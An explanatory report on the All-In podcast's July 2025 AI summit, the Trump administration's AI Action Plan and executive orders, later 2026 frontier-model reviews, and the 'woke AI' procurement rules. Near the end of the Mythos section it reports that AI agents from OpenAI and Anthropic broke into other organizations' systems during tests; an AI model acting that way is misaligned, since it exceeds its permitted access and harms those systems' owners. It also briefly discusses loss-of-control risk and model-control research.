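# The All-In Podcast and the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan, July 2025

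## The summit, its hosts and the documents released that day

"Winning the AI Race" was a one-day summit on artificial intelligence in Washington on 23 July 2025. Its hosts were the All-In podcast, a talk show about business and technology, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of American lawmakers and technology investors. The Trump administration used the summit to release its national AI strategy, a 28-page document titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. President Donald Trump gave a speech and signed three executive orders on AI, which are written presidential instructions that bind federal agencies but are not statutes. David Sacks, one of All-In's four hosts, was also the White House's special adviser on AI and is listed as one of the plan's three authors.

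### The hosts

The four hosts call one another "besties" on air. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) described all of them as tech investors and entrepreneurs. Jason Calacanis invests in young companies and usually moderates. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs the investment firm Social Capital. David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, organized much of the summit. According to *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025), Sacks is a former PayPal executive whose firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in Airbnb, Reddit and the defense startup Anduril. Such holdings have drawn questions about conflicts of interest.

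Sacks's formal title in July 2025 was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, but nearly everyone, including Trump, called him the "czar", an informal Washington term for an official who coordinates policy across agencies without running one of them. In the summit's opening session, recorded in All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, Sacks said he had never expected to go into government. He said Trump's appearance on the podcast "a year or so ago" had begun a relationship that eventually led to the job offer. That episode came out in June 2024, during the presidential campaign.

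Trump told much the same story that afternoon. In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he recalled that everybody he knew had seen the episode, and that he had asked who "that guy" was. He then began a sentence about what he might do if he "ever" got in, but turned to his election results before finishing it. Both men put the podcast first, but it was probably not the only factor. Goldman reported that Sacks also hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024.

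### A summit in ten days

The summit took place in the Andrew Mellon Auditorium, a neoclassical hall where Franklin Roosevelt announced military conscription in 1940 and the North Atlantic Treaty's founding members signed it in 1949. Goldman put the audience at several hundred and described white plush chairs, American flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers. A photograph in Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) shows Trump speaking in front of a backdrop that read "The Hill & Valley Forum" and "ALL-IN". One of the All-In hosts had helped to write the policy Trump was announcing.

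Friedberg told the audience that the organizers had put the day together in about ten days. A few minutes earlier, Calacanis had said a couple of weeks. Either was very little time to assemble a president, a vice president and several cabinet secretaries, who presumably came more because of Sacks's office than because of the size of the podcast's audience. Trump thanked Sacks for organizing the summit, while Calacanis credited Friedberg's team and Jacob Helberg's.

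Helberg co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which first met in March 2023 out of concern about Chinese influence on the American technology industry. He too was on his way into government, as Trump's nominee to lead economic diplomacy at the State Department. The forum's other two founders, the investors Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov, also shared the stage. The listing for All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race Part 1* thanks two partners, the payments company Visa and the New York Stock Exchange, "for making this happen." Jeffrey Sprecher, the chief executive of the exchange's parent company, is married to Kelly Loeffler, one of the day's speakers.

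Friedberg said the organizers wanted three kinds of guests: companies in industries that could not have existed a decade earlier, companies in the industries on which AI depends (he listed mining, energy, chips, chip factories and data centers), and officials to talk about the government's part. He also said the press was wrong to report that AI destroys jobs, and that the summit was a chance to show the jobs it was creating.

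All-In published the proceedings in five parts. Part 1 begins with the hosts and Helberg, who introduce Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Four people from industry follow him: Chris Power of the manufacturer Hadrian, Jake Loosararian of Gecko Robotics, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, and Paul Buchheit of the startup investor Y Combinator, who created Gmail. Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, speaks last. Other speakers that day included Vice President JD Vance, the chip executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, James Litinsky of the rare-earth mining company MP Materials, Chase Lochmiller of the data center builder Crusoe, and Trump himself.

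According to its chapter list, the All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race Part 4* features Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then Interior Secretary Doug Burgum together with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The orders Trump signed that day assigned work to three of their four departments. Bessent put the largest technology companies' spending on AI at about $300 billion a year, roughly 1% of the economy, and hoped that a productivity boom would follow the construction boom. Burgum and Wright, who lead the administration's National Energy Dominance Council, talked about electricity. One of the hosts told them that American generating capacity stood at about one terawatt and would reach perhaps two by 2040, while China's would go from three to eight. Wright answered that power companies had planned to close 100 gigawatts of plants by 2030, and that the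 administration was stopping most of those closures.

Kratsios had only about nine minutes, including the hosts' questions, to explain a national strategy, and Burgum and Wright shared seventeen. Trump spoke for far longer, giving what was, according to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*, the first major speech on AI of his second term. Its central line, as worded in the White House's *President Trump at AI Summit*, was "I'm here today to declare that America is going to win it." He also said he disliked the word "artificial" and asked whether somebody could change the name.

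The four hosts discussed the summit and the documents released that day in an 84-minute recap episode, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print* (2025), which came out on 1 August. According to the podcast's chapter marks, they spent about 15 minutes on the summit and the speech, 18 on the executive orders and "unbiased AI", and 22 on copyright and patents. They spent the rest on the privacy of chatbot conversations and the state of the economy.

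### How the administration wrote the plan

The rush was due to a deadline set by Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his term. It gave three officials 180 days to submit an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which made the plan due on 22 July, the day before the summit. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, and the January order required the same officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed the new policy.

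The officials were the president's assistant for science and technology, his assistant for national security and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Working on the plan was therefore part of Sacks's job from the start. Kratsios told the summit that the work began with a public request for information, which drew more than 10,000 responses, including some from technology companies and Hollywood actors. His office then consulted the agencies that deal with AI. The number of responses indicates public interest, but it is harder to know how much any of them changed the text.

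Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed the finished document, Rubio in his second role as national security adviser. It is less clear who drafted it. Goldman credited Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the primary staff drafter. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, written that day, Ball named the three officials as authors, thanked the agencies for comments without which the document "would be far weaker", and wrote throughout of what "we" had tried to do. These accounts are compatible, since senior officials often sign what their staff have drafted. But they don't establish how much of the plan Sacks wrote, which matters a little when he praises it on his own show.

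### Three pillars and ninety actions

The plan has three pillars, which the White House's outline divides into thirty sections. "Accelerate AI Innovation" has fifteen sections, which cover deregulation, the encouragement of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), worker retraining, scientific data, AI in the armed forces and the testing of AI systems. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, on subjects including permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and the training of electricians and other skilled workers. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, which cover exports, export controls and the security risks of advanced models.

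Most sections of the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), give a paragraph or so of reasoning and then a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", often with the name of the agency that should take the lead. The plan contains more than ninety of these actions, and they vary greatly in weight. One would have the government contract only with developers whose large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a request) are free of "top-down ideological bias". Another would start a research program, under the Pentagon's research agency, on how AI systems work inside and how to control them. The plan's stated reason is that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Under a third, officials would "explore" sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. Some would only have an agency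 convene a meeting or study a question, so the number of actions is a poor guide to how much would change.

The people behind the plan also described its pace differently. Kratsios said on stage that they had wanted things the government could accomplish in six to nine months, while Ball wrote of one to three years. They agreed with Sacks on the more important restriction, that the executive branch could take these steps by itself. Ball specified that it could do so with existing money and legal powers.

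In his summary of the pillars, Sacks departed from the document by calling the third one "the AI ecosystem". He explained it by analogy with Silicon Valley, where the company with the most developers on its platform and the most apps in its store comes to dominate its industry. He argued that the United States should likewise supply the whole world with the AI "stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. The idea does come from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which states in its introduction that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

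Sacks's description, though, fits only one of the third pillar's seven sections well, the one on exporting American AI to allies and partners. Two others cover enforcing and tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and another covers getting allies to adopt matching restrictions. The remaining three deal with Chinese influence in international bodies, biosecurity, and the national security risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. An app store's owner wants as many customers as possible, but the third pillar is meant both to spread American technology among friendly countries and to keep some of it from rivals. A listener who had only Sacks's version would have missed the second aim.

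### What the orders do, and what binds whom

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs agencies to speed up permits for large AI data centers and for the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Commerce Department must launch an initiative to provide financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives, and other departments must make federal land available. Agencies must also look for types of projects they can exempt from detailed environmental review. The order revoked one that Biden had signed in January 2025, though *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) found that both similarly emphasized quick permits and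 federal land.

Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The packages the government selects get priority access to federal loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Every proposal must still comply with American export controls.

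The remaining order, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies may buy.

Unlike the plan, the three orders impose legal obligations on agencies. Rubin, Damle and colleagues, lawyers writing for clients, point out that the AI Action Plan requires nothing of agencies or companies and only recommends actions for agencies to consider. For example, the plan recommends an export program with proposals from industry and help from the government's export lenders, in a passage quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*. The export order instructs a named cabinet secretary to establish that program by a set date.

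The orders still have limits. Those on data centers and exports apply only as far as existing law and available funds allow. Under their own terms, neither creates a right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot use them to sue over a late permit. Any president can also revoke them, as Trump had just done with Biden's data center order, which was barely six months old. Some of what Trump asked for in his speech cannot be done by executive order. He wanted a single federal AI standard that "supersedes all states", but overriding state law normally takes an act of Congress.

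## The case for fewer rules and for open models

Sacks made the case for light regulation in about two minutes of the summit's opening session. He said AI will have enormous consequences for the economy and national security, so the United States is in a global race that it would be "unthinkable" to lose. He argued that a country wins such a race by out-innovating its rivals, not by regulating, so the government should help companies invent and build, and remove whatever slows them down.

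Palihapitiya had explained on the All-In Podcast recording a minute or two earlier how a lead in AI turns into power, which Sacks did not do. He argued that the country that harnesses a leading technology collects most of the gains, can then debate at home how to share them, and moves from economic supremacy to military dominance. He blamed mistrust of technology for the rise of foreign competitors, which he called an "existential risk" to America's superpower status. AI safety researchers use the same phrase for threats to humanity's survival.

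How much it matters who wins depends on what winning means, and neither man said. On its page for the plan, the White House promises the winner a new era of "human flourishing", economic competitiveness and national security, but doesn't say what would count as winning. A lead of a few months is worth some money and prestige if AI spreads the way electricity did, but it is worth almost any sacrifice if the first country with a sufficiently capable system can keep pulling away from everyone else. Sacks's "unthinkable" makes sense only if something like the second case is true.

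Sacks's line about regulation is also weaker than it sounds. Supporters of safety rules propose them to prevent harm, not to win a race. He needed to show that the loss of speed would outweigh the harm prevented, and he didn't try to.

Kratsios had a more developed view of who should regulate. He expected companies to build AI into drones, self-driving cars and medical diagnostics, and the agencies that already oversee those products to regulate it. He did not think there would ever be a single law regulating AI. His approach is sensible for these products. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, knows more about how a diagnostic test can fail than a new AI regulator would. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that can find security holes in other people's software, because no existing agency approves that kind of product, a problem the White House ran into in 2026.

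### What the speakers and the plan conceded about risk

Vance opposed what he called "safetyism", an attitude he attributed to the Biden administration and to many of America's friends in Europe. In his All-In Podcast session, he explained that he had given a speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 to announce that America was done with overregulating. He argued that people who are terrified of AI's problems won't embrace its potential, and will get the worst of the problems with none of the benefits. If overregulation let China catch up, he said, Americans should blame their own leaders. But he also thought that constant comparison with China could become a "crutch" and distract from building good things, a milder view of the race than Sacks's.

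Vance conceded that AI has problems, naming consumer protection, data privacy, and the danger that AI companies would take people's data and censor them, as he said big technology companies had done in 2020 and 2021. He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. Trump was vaguer but went a little further. In the speech, included in All-In's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, he said the technology brought potential "for peril as well as for progress", and treated this as another reason for America to be first. He also wanted rules, as long as they were "smart".

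Sacks did not mention any danger from AI when he introduced the plan, although the document he signed discusses the subject in some detail. In its introduction, the White House (2025) promises to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The body of the plan, in AGORA's copy, warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, test frontier models for such risks "in partnership with" their developers. The section on evaluations would have the center help agencies run their own tests and bring officials and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan also adds a hackathon, in which academics would probe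 models for weaknesses, to the Pentagon's research program on how AI systems work. The plan's rationale for this research is largely military, since commanders can't rely on unpredictable systems.

The biosecurity section is the strictest. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, and the government would enforce this rather than accept "voluntary attestation". The plan has no comparable requirement for AI developers. It only invites them to cooperate, even if they are training a model that might help someone design a pathogen. This difference is arguably justified, because a DNA order is a physical bottleneck and fairly easy to check, whereas the science of testing what a model can do is young. The plan acknowledges this by proposing to fund that science.

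### State laws: from a failed ban to a bargain

The plan differed more clearly from the president's position on state AI laws. It would withhold federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but would not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Agencies that distribute AI funds would consider each state's "regulatory climate", and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules obstruct its work. The plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent". State legislators would have to guess which word applied to a bill, and the uncertainty alone might deter some of them.

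Trump wanted to replace the states' rules with one federal standard. He argued that with fifty sets of laws, the most restrictive state governs everyone, so a single governor who dislikes the industry could put a company out of business. He said someone had warned him just before the speech that this was an unpopular thing to say. Three weeks earlier, on 1 July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from his budget bill. The House's version would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years, with no federal rules to take their place.

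Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, have since tried two other routes, one of which is executive pressure. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a December 2025 order that told the Commerce Department to list excessively burdensome state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants as leverage. The order took the plan's funding idea much further but left the state laws in force.

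The other route is a bargain in Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, fourteen months after the Action Plan, Senate negotiators had a draft that offered much larger concessions in return for preemption. It would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models,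 Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether federal law should override state AI rules. OpenAI wants federal law to replace them. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has proposed getting large states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws and then having Congress adopt the result nationally. Anthropic reportedly opposes overriding state safety laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Meanwhile, states have continued to write AI safety bills.

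### Open models and whose technology the world uses

The argument for open-weight models depends mostly on whose technology everyone else builds with, and less on how fast American companies move. Sacks's app-store analogy extends easily to open models because free models attract developers, though he did not apply it to them in particular. The plan similarly says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. It adds that a startup can adapt an open model without depending on the company that made it, a business can run one on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments.

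Huang told the summit, in All-In's *Winning the AI Race Part 3*, that Chinese laboratories were the world's leading open-model companies, and he named DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as the top three models. Asked how big a threat they were, he answered that DeepSeek had been a great win for the United States. If it had run only on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, he said, hundreds of millions of downloads would have spread a rival platform. Because these models ran on American technology, their popularity helped to make that technology the world's standard, and half of the world's developers, by his count, are in China. He was also pleased that DeepSeek had reduced the energy needed for each step of reasoning, which lets a model think for longer.

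Nvidia can win by Huang's definition of victory no matter who makes the model, because it sells the chips. But the plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", and for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. A Brazilian firm that builds its product on Qwen and runs it on Nvidia chips is a success by Huang's standard but a failure by the plan's. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the plan's export controls, since a Chinese laboratory that can't buy American chips has a strong reason to design its next model for Huawei's.

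Given these ambitions, the plan's measures are rather modest. It recommends a better financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It would expand and make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, models and data. It also promises a new federal research strategy. The only measure that mentions open models directly would have the Commerce Department convene interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. None of these measures pays anyone to train an American open model, and the plan leaves the decision to release one to its developer. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed American models by some months.

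The plan's section on open models does not discuss the main objection to them, which is that nobody can recall released weights. If the developer of a closed model discovers that it helps people write malware, the developer can fix it, restrict access or switch it off. Once the weights are public, copies sit on machines the developer doesn't control, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. So the developer of an open model has to judge the risk correctly before release, including from uses nobody has thought of yet.

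Supporters of open models reply that openness helps people who protect computer systems as well as those who attack them, and that without it a few closed companies would own the market. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reportedly made this case through an open-weight alliance. Supporters can add that American restrictions would not remove Chinese weights from the internet. This is hard to answer for anything Chinese open models can already do, but much less persuasive at the frontier, where an American release would give everyone abilities they could not yet download elsewhere.

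### The safety critics' answer to the race

Someone who fears catastrophic risk can accept that AI brings great power and that China is competing for it, and still reject Sacks's conclusion. Winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and the AI Action Plan acknowledges that engineers understand today's models poorly. If developers cannot reliably control a much more powerful system, the country that builds it first will also be the first to lose control of it, and the damage could spread beyond its borders. Racing makes this more likely, because every competitor has a reason to cut short the tests that delay it and can use the others' haste as an excuse. A rival could also erase the lead by stealing the weights. The race seems so urgent because the first very capable system could let its owner leave everyone else behind, but a system that powerful would also make any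 mistake with it much worse.

The race's defenders reply that American restraint does not slow China down, and that a cautious United States might end up facing the same dangerous systems under the control of a less friendly country. This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weak one against a few weeks of testing, provided that the American lead is longer than the tests. Anthropic, which is in the race itself, has called for mandatory testing, independent evaluations and government power to block dangerous models. So the practical disagreement is often about how long a review should take and whether a company can refuse it, and the White House had to decide both in 2026.

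### Mythos and the shrinking review

*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes Mythos, a highly capable model from Anthropic, as the first serious challenge to the doctrine that Sacks had helped to build. It reports that in May the model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider oversight of frontier models before release. They drafted an order with a 90-day review, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but put off, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left his White House job. According to Basu, they argued that three months was too long in frontier AI and that China would race ahead while American laboratories waited. This argument, much the same as the one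 Sacks had made at the summit, led to changes in the order's text.

The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* noted, and made participation voluntary. It also disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called it "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, and later events support that reading.

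In mid-June a directive from the Commerce Department's export control bureau forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and in some cases officials approved access one customer at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a soft compliance system. She argued that a company may call its participation voluntary but cannot refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask what the criteria were.

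The order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments the lead in designing classified tests of a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. A model that exceeds a classified threshold falls under the review. On 4 August officials showed the framework to more than a dozen companies, but a month later they had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. It is also very different from Kratsios's picture of familiar agencies regulating familiar products. By August the White House had not put any one department or official in charge.

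Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review leaves out open-weight models. The exemption fits the plan's support for such models, but it means that the government checks models their makers could still withdraw and not open models, which nobody can withdraw. This is tolerable while open models trail the frontier, but it will be hard to defend once one of them can do what alarmed officials about Mythos. The exemption has also done little for the developers of open models, whom officials largely left out of the August preview. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the big companies that have read the rules.

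The public argument became cruder. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the company was developing AI too quickly, and his warning spread widely. Sacks and his co-hosts suggested on the podcast that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming election and the growing threat from open-source AI. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has also blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump, who had spoken of peril and asked for smart rules fourteen months earlier, posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, while his administration was still running its secret review, he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the talk of an AI takeover was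 a hoax.

Huang was more careful than the president. He found predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but he praised Coxon's courage and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of their control (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

Sacks can fairly point out that American companies still have the strongest models and kept their lead without a licensing law. A White House spokesman told Basu that the lead had widened under Trump. But the administration most committed to Sacks's doctrine forced two models offline less than a year after the summit. That is hard to explain if the dangers were a political invention, and the claim of a coordinated campaign doesn't explain it either. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken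 into other organizations' systems during tests. Those incidents show that two leading developers had failed to keep their own systems within bounds, though they fall far short of a catastrophe and don't show that one is coming.

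## The ban on "woke AI" in federal purchasing

Executive Order 14319, one of three orders Trump signed at the summit, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Woke" is a loose and usually hostile word for progressive views on race, sex and gender. By "woke AI" the administration means models that it says put such views ahead of accuracy. Sacks wanted fewer rules for AI companies, but this order was his favorite of the three even though it added rules for companies that sell to the government.

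### Censorship that nobody notices

In the recap episode, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Sacks said that talk about "woke" is really about censorship. In his account, social media companies suppressed views on ideological grounds until Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, and AI was on track to do the same before Trump's election. He thought AI censorship would be worse because it would be harder to see. People whose posts disappear usually find out, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never learn that its developer slanted the answer. He spoke of models "rewriting history in real time" and brainwashing children.

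His best point is that a slant in a chatbot's answer is harder to see than the deletion of a post, because there is no unslanted original to compare the answer with. But this is true of a slant in any direction, including one that a government has encouraged.

Friedberg asked whether private companies could still build whatever they liked under the order. Sacks said they could, but the government would not spend taxpayers' money on models that had given up accuracy for an agenda. Friedberg later asked whether Sacks would make neutrality a law for everyone if he could, and Sacks said no. Calacanis compared the policy to the administration's treatment of universities, which are allowed to be biased but have no right to federal funding.

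Friedberg also asked whether biased models were still a widespread problem. Sacks said the concern had been much bigger six months earlier and that since the election the "woke stuff" was "going away on its own", but he defended the order as a way to keep it from returning. His concession makes the order less urgent. It also suggests that companies that changed their models after the election may only have been moving toward the winner's views.

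### What the order requires

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives three examples of bias without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve pictures, but the order's requirements apply to language models, which it defines by their "natural-language responses". Agencies can decide whether to extend the principles to other kinds of AI.

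Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality principle, models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

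That exception makes the order less strict than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's specifications, its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation). The government is supposed to avoid asking for the model's weights where practicable. So a developer that openly builds in a political judgment seems to pass the second part of the neutrality test but may still fail the first, and the order doesn't explain how the two parts relate.

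The White House budget office had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors room to comply in different ways, and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. Every later contract for a language model must include the two principles. If a vendor loses a contract because it broke the principles and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, it must pay the cost of removing the model from the agency's systems, which the order does not cap.

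### What Biden's order had asked for

Sacks blamed the bias partly on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. He first said the order had about twenty pages "encouraging" developers to put DEI values into their models. Two minutes later he said the Biden administration had required this of all models and had not distinguished government purchasing from private products.

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) doesn't support the stronger claim. Its section on equity and civil rights takes up about three of 36 printed pages and tells agencies to address unlawful discrimination where people use AI in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing. The order's requirements for developers of the most powerful models were about safety. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how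 they protected their models' weights, and what they found in adversarial tests. Those tests could cover discriminatory outputs, but having to report the results didn't require developers to adopt any values.

Two other passages come closer to what Sacks described. One required the health department to plan for "incorporation of equity principles" in AI used in health and human services. The other required the budget office to write rules for the government's own AI, under which agencies would assess and reduce "disparate impacts", or unequal effects on different groups. The second passage also called for recommendations on applying those practices to AI that agencies bought, and on safeguards against discriminatory outputs. A company that wanted federal business therefore had some reason to adjust its models. But this passage made the distinction between public and private use that Sacks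 said was missing, and it relied partly on purchasing, as Trump's order does.

### From guidance to contract clauses

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, signed the guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses they may also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.

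The memorandum sets no minimum score for models. It exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license, as well as national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. It also says that the principles matter more for some tasks than for others. Neutrality, for example, is less relevant than truthfulness to a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

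Agencies then had to write these requirements into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its purchasing staff, includes a complete contract clause. By default, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, correct, at its own expense, any problems the government finds, and recheck the system every year. If it doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't cover contracts with the outside organizations that manage and operate the department's sites. The letter also requires a review of each system's civil rights implications before purchase, a requirement that would also have fit the Biden administration's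 approach.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, had a harder time. According to LexBlog, its March 2026 draft let the government test a system for bias at any time without disclosing its methods, and end the contract if the contractor failed to meet the principles. Companies objected, and in June the agency published a milder version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version would require the government to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time for repairs, and would cap decommissioning costs. The revision also dropped a reference to DEI.

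In August, Will (2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the revised clause, including to the principles themselves. The GSA issued the clause around the end of September, more than a year after Trump signed the order. Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). In October, the Pentagon sent its own purchasing officials a memo on the two principles, according to Harper (2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

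### Measuring neutrality

A contract that ties payment to neutrality requires a way to measure whether a model is neutral, and there is no agreed method. The large laboratories have tried to build tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions presented as the model's own. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

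OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. The percentage is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. A grader compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The grader was a Claude model, though GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, a higher rate of agreement than among human raters in a similar exercise. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-5, which ran without a system prompt while Claude and Grok had theirs, and Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably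 change the results.

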